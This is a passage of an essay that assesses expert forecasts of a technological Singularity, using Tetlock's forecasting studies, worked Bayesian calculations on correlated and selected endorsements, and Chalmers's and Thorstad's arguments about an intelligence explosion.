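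The best reply to the charge of trespassing is that some questions span many fields and have no single expert. Ballantyne calls these hybridised questions. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. The Singularity is also a hybridised question, because forecasting it involves both when AI will do research and how quickly the economy will change. If AI researchers and economists had to keep to their own fields, nobody could discuss the whole forecast.

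I think this is a good answer to anyone who dismisses Hawking for being "only" a physicist. It also gives his name less weight, because he could speak with authority about only one part of the question. Ballantyne suggests that people who have to trespass should never do it alone. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they know how and to whom to defer.

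Hawking's 2014 article meets that condition fairly well, since one of his co-authors was the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The September 2026 paper does better, because its authors come from several fields. But experts disagree, and Hawking's article would presumably have been much less alarming if he had written it with LeCun.

### Clarke's law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke is often quoted on how far to trust eminent scientists. He wrote that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* dates this law to 1962 and reports that Clarke defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty, so he wasn't entirely serious.

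Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the chapter containing Clarke's examples. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked people who expected to harness its energy. He died in 1937, and five years later physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within fifty years of his death, astronomers were finding out by analysing starlight.

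Clarke chose these stories because the sceptics were wrong. Scientists have also said that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and they were right about every one. A fair test would include all those machines, and the second half of Clarke's law would probably fail that test. In 1977 the writer Isaac Asimov proposed an exception to the law, writing that when the public takes up an idea with great fervour and distinguished elderly scientists denounce it, the scientists are probably right.

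The first half of the law is safer, mainly because it is hard to prove that something is impossible. If nobody has built a machine yet, somebody still might. But Pauling is a counterexample, because he was a highly distinguished scientist who said that vitamin C could treat cancer, and the studies contradicted him.

If the law is true anyway, it supports Hawking's claim that machines could surpass human minds and counts against Pinker's "Never, ever", but it doesn't help with dates. According to Clarke, the mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. Babbage was right that such machines were possible, but engineers of his day couldn't make the parts accurately enough, and computers didn't arrive until the 1940s. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon described flying machines and ships that one man could steer, more than six hundred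 years before they were built.

We can learn little about timing even from Rutherford's mistake. Clarke thought that without the war, people might have taken most of a century to harness atomic energy. Someone who knew in 1937 that it was possible would therefore have had no good way to tell whether it would take five years or ninety.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested expert forecasts since the 1980s by asking specialists for probabilities and comparing them with what happened. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he says that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. He contrasts foxes, who draw on many ideas, with hedgehogs, who are very confident in one big idea. Foxes forecast better on average, but journalists prefer hedgehogs. Since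 journalists help decide which experts become famous, a list of famous names probably contains too many hedgehogs. Kurzweil looks like a hedgehog because he has relied on one curve for decades, though that doesn't make the curve wrong.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the claim, sometimes made, that Tetlock's original study showed experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But experts in that study did struggle to beat "trespassers from other fields", and on some questions they struggled to beat a simple projection from past rates. This weakens the case for trusting an AI researcher's forecasts while dismissing Hawking's.

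Tetlock and his co-authors also scored some much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people how likely various countries were to become nuclear powers or have their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The outcomes were all known by 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy declined the further ahead people forecast, and it fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

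Forecasting 25 years ahead isn't hopeless, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, and they admit that the samples were small and the forecasters were rushed. A Singularity would be a fast change that has never happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from.

Forecasters also tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

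1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Someone who gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving each year should give it about a 10% chance of arriving within five years, 18% within ten and 40% within 25. A person who answers 10%, 12% and 15% either expects the yearly chance to fall sharply or hasn't calculated the cumulative probability.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That came true if beating the world chess champion is enough, but probably not if the machine also had to be good at anything else. Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%. Tetlock's later project, which identified the first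 superforecasters, avoided these problems, but most of its forecasts covered only the next one to six months.

### Ninety-five predictions about AI

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined forecasts of AI itself. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. He used the middle of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. If a forecaster had dated only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

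The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, whatever year they were made. That was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

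That conclusion rests on a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, where "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's intuition. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appear in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist who reported Minsky's doubtful quotation, seems to have counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala both accept that the finding was an error.

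Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | Share who put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Share who put it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though each is small. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, so the difference may have existed before the researchers learned anything about the subject, and it doesn't show that they knew more.

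Neither the wide disagreement nor the paper's reasons for expecting experts to do badly depend on the misread column. Experts do best when they perform the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI does it a few times in a career and may die before learning the answer. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take, but not at estimating when someone will have a new idea, such as one that solves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when they wrote. Forecasters who rely on computing power assume that AI is a matter of hard work, and Armstrong and Sotala think they first have to show that it needs no new ideas.

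They also write that physicists and chief executives are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, although their data don't test this. For statements by non-experts, they suggest asking whether the prediction would be just as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury. Hawking's argument about particles would be, but his prediction that computers will overtake humans within a hundred years would be much less convincing, because he gave little argument for it.

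### Dating the event within one's own lifetime

Pattie Maes of MIT suggested that forecasters' dates reflected their hope of living long enough to benefit. In 1993 she listed colleagues who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. The dates matched those years, so each colleague expected the technology in time to be saved by it. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the author Joel Garreau.

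Armstrong and Sotala tried to confirm the law and failed. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. The pattern may have been real among the handful of colleagues Maes asked about uploading, since Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of predictions about human-level AI, but it doesn't hold for AI forecasters in general. Kurzweil doesn't fit it well either, since he was born in 1948 and would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045.

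The test used a strict version of the law, in which people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives. In a looser version, they predict only that it will arrive within their lifetimes. This is harder to test because any forty-year-old who says "in twenty years", whatever their reason, has named a date they can expect to see.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, writes in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012) that he becomes suspicious whenever a prophet places the biggest event in history within the prophet's own lifetime. That's a reasonable ground for caution, but if the event ever happens, some people alive at the time may have predicted it for good reasons. Shermer also forecast that AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence. Like Allen, he assumed that people would have to understand brains first, and he pointed out that scientists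 couldn't yet explain how a roundworm thinks. His forecast has therefore lost much of its support, although its date is a long way off.

### The last eighteen months

The most recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

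Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

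The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged small gains in low test scores. On the curve these scores were following, a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores were about to climb quickly.

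The forecasts about the wider world were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment or total economic output by now, and there has been little. A Singularity would have to change the world and not only test scores, so the accuracy of these forecasts partly offsets the misses on mathematics. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Many of them missed because progress stayed on the faster trend, so those misses are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones.

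An older tournament suggests that forecasters don't always underestimate technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. But both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

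The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people's forecasts were over those three years and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A reader therefore can't assume that the best short-range forecasters have the most reliable long-range views. The catastrophe questions weren't about the Singularity, but they had the same difficulty, because nobody had a track record on anything similar.

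Recent errors can still help us revise a long forecast. Suppose that in April 2025 someone expected human-level AI in 25 years, and that progress over the next 18 months was twice as fast as she had assumed. Those 18 months covered three years' worth of her expected progress, leaving 22. If progress then returns to the pace she assumed, the date moves from April 2050 to October 2048. If it stays twice as fast, the date is October 2037. The progress already made shortens her forecast by only a year and a half, and the other eleven years depend on whether the faster pace lasts.

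## Calculating how far endorsements raise the probability

A reader who knows which speakers are experts still has to decide how far to change her mind when one of them endorses a forecast. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often such a person would endorse the forecast if it were true, divided by how often they would endorse it if it were false. Nobody has measured those rates for the Singularity, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

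### Updating by odds

Suppose a reader gives a Singularity by 2045 a 10% chance before she hears what any scientist thinks. She also believes that 30% of scientists would endorse the forecast if it were true and 15% if it were false, so each endorsement has a ratio of 2. The rule for updating is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If six scientists endorse the forecast independently of one another, the calculation has four steps:

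1. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11.
2. Six endorsements with a ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 2⁶, or 64.
3. The new odds are 64/9, or 7.1 to 1.
4. The new probability is 7.1/(7.1 + 1), or about 88%.

A single endorsement would have raised her figure only to 18%, so most of the increase comes from multiplying the effects of all six. If she had started at 1% instead of 10%, the same six endorsements would have raised her figure to 39%. And if she arrived at 10% partly because she had read Hawking's interviews, she can't count his endorsement again.

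A ratio of 2 is probably too high for the older endorsements. A scientist's opinion can help predict whether there will be a Singularity by 2045 only if it reflects evidence that existed when she gave it. There was very little such evidence in 2001, so Hawking would probably have told Focus the same thing even if AI were going to stall in 2030.

### When the speakers share sources

The figure of 88% assumes that the six scientists reached their views separately. If they read the same books and talked to the same people, they may all have made the same mistake. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for *n* experts when every pair has the same correlation *r*:

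effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Six experts with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5, independent experts. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 64 to 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The new odds are 2.8/9, or 0.31, and the probability is about 24%.

| Correlation | Effective endorsements | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 47% |
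| 0.6 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% |

Adding more endorsements hardly helps, because the effective number of experts can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 when the correlation is 0.6. Even a thousand endorsements would raise the reader's 10% to only 26%. In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba tells business managers that ten similar experts may be worth two or three independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

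The figure of 0.6 comes from a study that Broomell and Budescu describe, in which thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine estimated how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Other researchers found higher correlations, from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures are only a loose guide to the Singularity. The formula was made for numerical estimates, so applying it to endorsements is a rule of thumb. The formula also needs the correlation between the experts' errors, and experts can agree because they are right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer five questions in six correctly will agree at least two thirds of the time, even if neither has influenced the other.

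### Six names from a thousand

So far the reader has assumed that she happened to come across six scientists and that all of them endorsed the forecast. But a writer might instead have searched for supporters among 1,000 scientists. By the reader's estimates, about 300 of them would endorse the forecast if it were true and about 150 if it were false. The writer could find six names either way, so the ratio for the list is almost exactly 1, and the probability stays near 10%. Even with only 100 scientists to choose from, the writer could find six supporters of a false forecast more than 99% of the time.

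Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, imagines a lawsuit over contaminated soil in which a party can hire one expert after another and call only the one whose result helps its case. If the soil is clean and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding contamination, the chance of at least one false finding is 54% with 15 tests and 99% with 100. A party that keeps hiring until it finds an expert who agrees will always find one, so the testimony has "zero informational content". Gelbach discusses Judge Richard Posner's proposal to make lawyers name every expert they approached.

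Suppose the reader gets that kind of disclosure. Somebody drew 20 scientists at random, asked them all, and found six who endorsed the forecast. She now has to count the other 14 as well:

1. The six endorsements have a combined ratio of 64, as before.
2. If the forecast is true, 70% of scientists would not endorse it, and if it is false, 85% would not. Each of the 14 therefore has a ratio of 0.70/0.85, or 0.82.
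3. Fourteen such ratios multiply to 0.066, and 64 × 0.066 is 4.2.
4. The new odds are 4.2/9, or 0.47, and the probability is about 32%.

The same six people could supply the endorsements in both cases, but the random sample is stronger evidence because the reader would expect six supporters in 20 if the forecast were true and only three if it were false. If only three had supported it, her probability would have fallen to about 3%, although a writer could still have named three distinguished supporters. The calculation treats the 20 opinions as independent, so the 32% would also be lower if the scientists drew on shared sources.

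Many people don't make these corrections. In Enke's experiments in *What You See Is All There Is*, a substantial fraction of participants drew conclusions from the information in front of them and ignored how it had been selected. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it came from one source as when the reports came from independent sources.

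### Lists of sceptics

A list of scientists who reject the Singularity needs the same discount. If 15% of scientists would publicly reject a true forecast and 30% a false one, each independent rejection halves the odds that the forecast is true. Six would cut the reader's probability from 10% to about 0.2%. But a sceptic with 1,000 scientists to choose from could find six rejections whether or not the forecast was true, so this list also leaves the reader's probability near 10%. Someone who dismisses a list headed by Hawking and then cites Pinker, Moore and Bryson against the Singularity makes the same mistake as someone who cites Hawking's list in support of it.

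Opponents of evolution have long published lists of scientists who doubt it. NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, parodied them with *Project Steve*, a list of scientists who support evolution and are called Steve or a variant such as Stephanie. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so each signatory represents about 100 scientists of any name who would support evolution. By October 2016 the list had 1,400 signatories, which implies about 140,000 supporters.

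The National Center for Science Education (NCSE) keeps a list of scientists who support evolution and are named Steve. The joke works because a scientist's first name has nothing to do with her opinion of evolution. The list isn't quite a survey, because the Steves volunteered and NCSE didn't count those who would have refused. It shows that supporters are numerous, but not what share of scientists they make up. Nobody has made a similar list of scientists who expect a Singularity, but it would be more informative than most existing lists.

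### Whether followers count

The correlation formula gives a follower's agreement little or no weight. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Goldman, who came up with the example of a guru with slavish disciples, thinks numbers alone should not sway a layperson. He wouldn't advise siding with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

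Coady rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree*. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his reply with people who believe a weather forecaster because they know her record. These people can be good judges of forecasters without knowing anything about the weather. If they are, their trust is evidence that she is reliable, even though they repeat whatever she predicts.

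The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also defends followers, provided they think about whom and what they believe. Barnett discusses her argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. Suppose Beth gets five questions in six right, and an onlooker has no idea whether the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Once he sees that Beth wrote "yes", he should be 83% confident of it. What he should think when he sees the same answer on Chad's paper depends on how Chad got it:

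- If Chad copied blindly, the onlooker stays at 83%.
- If Chad checked the answer and would have caught half of Beth's mistakes, he agrees whenever she is right but only half the time she is wrong. That is a ratio of 2, and the onlooker rises to 91%.
- If Chad solved the problem alone and is as good as Beth, the onlooker rises to 96%.

Barnett's test is whether someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's. Agreement that was certain in advance adds nothing, however many people agree. The test also applies to people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chick by one method, and one woman who uses a different, equally reliable method. If nobody ever misapplies a method, the millions count for no more than she does. Similarly, people who date human-level AI by dividing Moravec's estimate for the brain by the price of computing will all get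 roughly the same year, whether or not they have read one another's work.

Barnett also has an answer to cases like Coady's. If we already know that people have checked the forecaster's record and approved of it, their agreement about tomorrow's weather adds no further evidence, because we have already counted their approval. That seems right, and it leaves the two sides less to disagree about. It also makes Coady's defence hard to apply to the Singularity, because Kurzweil's followers have had much less of a record to check.

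However, agreement among more independent experts isn't always more reliable. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) criticises a supposed proof that it is. The proof assumes that dependent experts are no more likely than independent ones to agree on a truth, so all their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If one assumes the opposite, the result reverses.

At the rates in the example, two independent scientists would both endorse a true forecast 9% of the time and a false one 2.25% of the time, a ratio of 4. If they both rely on an excellent experiment, they might both endorse a true forecast 27% of the time and a false one still only 2.25% of the time, a ratio of 12. But if they share a mistake, they might both endorse the forecast 9% of the time whether it is true or false, and their agreement would not raise the forecast's probability. The correlation formula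 is therefore appropriate only when the speakers share errors. That seems the safer assumption for forecasts decades ahead, because there is no excellent experiment to share.

Wright thinks independence is valuable because it exposes a claim to more critical viewpoints, which makes a group less likely to accept a false one. If so, the September 2026 paper by Chan and 21 co-authors should count as one endorsement, because they wrote it together. But it may be a better endorsement than usual, because they came from several fields and could criticise one another's assumptions.

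### Insiders

Endorsements from employees of AI companies need a separate calculation, because these employees have private information and often a stake in what people believe. Private information raises the ratio. An insider who has used unreleased systems might endorse a true forecast 60% of the time and a false one 15% of the time, a ratio of 4. One such endorsement would raise the reader's probability from 10% to 31%.

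A stake in the forecast lowers the ratio, since some insiders would endorse the forecast whatever evidence they had seen. If half of all insiders would do so, insiders as a group endorse a true forecast 80% of the time and a false one 57.5% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.4, and an endorsement raises a prior probability of 10% to only 13%.

The same stake doesn't make a refusal to endorse weaker evidence. Only the insiders who follow the evidence refuse, and they refuse a true forecast 40% of the time and a false one 85%. A refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.47, whether or not there are other insiders who always endorse, and it lowers a 10% probability to 5%. Likewise, if a sceptic's company would benefit from today's AI reaching a dead end, his admission that it was about to succeed would be stronger evidence than another of his objections.

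In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that we are often in this situation. Counting more insiders doesn't solve this problem. Colleagues at one company see the same internal results and own shares in the same business, so their information and their biases are correlated.

### From "possible" to "likely by 2045"

All these calculations assume that the scientists endorsed the forecast in question, a Singularity by 2045. Many endorsements support only the claim that superhuman machines are possible. Perhaps 95% of scientists would accept that claim if a Singularity is going to happen by 2045, and 90% would if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.06, and one endorsement raises the reader's probability from 10% to 10.5%. Six independent ones would raise it to about 13%, compared with 88% if the scientists had endorsed the forecast itself.

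When a scientist endorses only a conditional claim, the endorsement can't raise the probability of the whole forecast above that of the condition. Suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that AI will take over its own research by 2045, and a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would follow if it did. Her probability for both is 5%. If a scientist she trusts persuades her that the explosion would be 80% likely in that case, the figure rises to 8%. Even if she became certain that the explosion would follow, the figure would reach only 10%, because the scientist has told her nothing about whether AI will take over its own research.

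Of the six famous names on many such lists (Hawking, Rees, Kaku, Minsky, Moravec and Bostrom), only Moravec came close to endorsing that date. Rees expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he said in 2026 that he didn't believe we would reach the Singularity. He therefore belongs with the 14 in the random sample who didn't endorse the forecast.

### When a small probability is enough

A reader who stays at 10% may still have good reason to prepare. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much harm it would prevent, as well as on probability:

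prepare if probability × harm prevented > cost

Suppose a badly handled Singularity would do $10 trillion of harm, and $1 billion of safety research would reduce that harm by 1%, or $100 billion. The research is then worth funding if the chance of a Singularity is above 1%. A reader who puts the chance at 10% and an enthusiast who puts it at 88% should both support the research, without having to settle their disagreement first.

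A more expensive precaution is justified only at a higher probability. If a restriction on AI development cost $50 billion and prevented the same $100 billion of harm, it would be worth adopting only if the chance of a Singularity were above 50%. The enthusiast should support the restriction, but someone who puts the chance at 24% should not, so whether the endorsements were independent matters a great deal here.

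The reasoning can also go wrong if people put no limit on the harm, because any probability above zero would then justify any amount of spending, both on the Singularity and on every other disaster that somebody can describe. Governments have limited money, so they have to compare the Singularity with pandemics and nuclear war, which requires an honest estimate of how likely it is. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a good case for preparing for the Singularity is likewise not evidence that it will happen.

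## Evidence on whether AI can speed up its own improvement

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, so companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how much they do and how much faster the research goes. These measurements give more direct evidence of whether an intelligence explosion is coming than distinguished people's opinions do. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to make the next one arrive sooner. Faster research alone doesn't show this, because a tool could double the speed of research once without causing any further acceleration.

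### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, rewrote Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) so that critics could say which step they reject. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

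1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has an exception for defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the machines, or a deliberate effort to stop them. This forecast is far slower than Kurzweil's. Chalmers wrote that human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him, though he thought it had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

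Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that brains appear to be machines, and people keep getting better at simulating machines. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers admits that the second argument doesn't rule out that human intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck.

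The second premise of David Chalmers's 2010 argument depends on how people build the first AI. They need an "extendible method", which is easy to improve and produces more intelligent systems when improved. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Companies now build AI this way, so the premise seems more plausible than it did in 2010.

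Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

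Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His main evidence against them was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He wrote that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

He also showed that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". Any ability will do if having more of it helps create systems with still more of it, and programming is an obvious candidate. The drawback of this version is that an explosion in programming ability might not bring much improvement in other abilities, such as curing diseases or keeping the peace.

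### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then keep growing fast for long enough to increase by several more orders of magnitude.

He has two complaints about the Turing example. First, it comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many later rounds. Second, Turing had an unusual gift for designing machines, which isn't the same as intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but designed no machines. I think both complaints are right and leave Chalmers with very little support for the proportionality thesis.

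Thorstad then argues that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's Law going from 1971 to 2014 only by expanding their research to offset an eighteen-fold fall in its productivity. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't increase the supply of easy ideas.

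Genewein, Franklin and 12 co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, have an answer to this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, accept that AI research will probably get harder too, but point out that artificial researchers are much quicker to recruit. It takes years to train a human scientist. A company with enough computers could run eighteen times as many copies of an AI within hours, if it took the computers away from other work. Even without that, they estimate that the computing power effectively available for AI grows about tenfold a year:

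1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11, which they round down to 10

At that rate, an eighteen-fold increase would take about 15 months, or just under two years if spending stopped growing. The same increase took the semiconductor industry four decades.

This is a strong argument against the claim that research must slow down as it gets harder. It doesn't show that research will accelerate, because a larger workforce also uses up the easy ideas sooner. It also covers only the thinking, and the artificial researchers still have to run experiments, as the DeepMind report acknowledges.

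Thorstad's other main objection about growth is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds hard to believe.

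Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic by design. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers had conceded that someone can always rescale intelligence so that his argument fails. An intelligence explosion depends on how much research a better AI gets done, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

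Thorstad also lists physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits are real, but they don't show how much further software can improve on existing chips.

The claim he disputes is also very ambitious. He concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Ten years of AI progress in one year might count as such a jump, and it would matter enormously even if growth then levelled off well before AI surpassed people by as much as people surpass mice.

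### What a growth model predicts

A simple equation covers most of the positions in this dispute. Let *C* be the capability of AI, and suppose that its growth rate varies as *C* to the power *k*:

(1/*C*) × d*C*/d*t* = *a* × *C*^*k*

Here *a* is a constant. Each time capability doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^*k*. If *k* is 0.3, growth becomes 23% faster with each doubling, so each doubling takes 81% (1/1.23) as long as the last. If *k* is −0.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The table below assumes the first doubling takes a year.

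| *k* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% as long | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 10 years | No end |
| −0.3 | 23% longer | 30 years | No end |

When *k* is above zero, progress accelerates and the total time for all the doublings is finite. With *k* at 0.3, the doublings take 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + ... years, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 years. At that point, capability becomes infinite in the equation. The mathematical meaning of "singularity" in most models comes from this result.

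The infinity is an unrealistic result of an equation that contains no limits. By the eighth doubling, capability would have to double in under three months, about as long as one large training run can last. By the fortieth, it would have to double in under three hours.

Forecasts from this type of curve have failed before. In 1960, researchers led by Heinz von Foerster fitted one to the growth of the world's population, and as Thorstad recalls, it reached infinity in 2026. The curve had described much of the twentieth century quite well, but then people began having fewer children, and the actual population is now a little over eight billion.

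But the equation could correctly describe the early acceleration even if it fails before capability becomes infinite. With *k* at 0.3, capability would grow 128-fold in about four years before each doubling took less time than a three-month training run.

### What decides whether *k* is above zero

Better AI contributes more research, which raises *k*, while ideas get harder to find, which lowers it. In the equation from the September paper by Chan and colleagues, *k* equals *λ* − *β*, which is 0.39 using their central figures.

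Economists usually describe such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add up two effects of better algorithms on the discovery of further ones:

- Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to discover, even if nobody uses AI as a researcher.
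- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes more to research.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the two elasticities add up to more than 1, and *k* is their sum minus 1. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise the pace of discovery by 0.4% through the first effect and by 0.7% through the second. The sum is 1.1, *k* is 0.1, and progress accelerates. If the second effect were only 0.5%, *k* would be −0.1 and progress would gradually slow.

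In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first effect is well below 1, which is why these industries need ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of software have found the same, so an intelligence explosion depends on the second effect, which older industries lacked.

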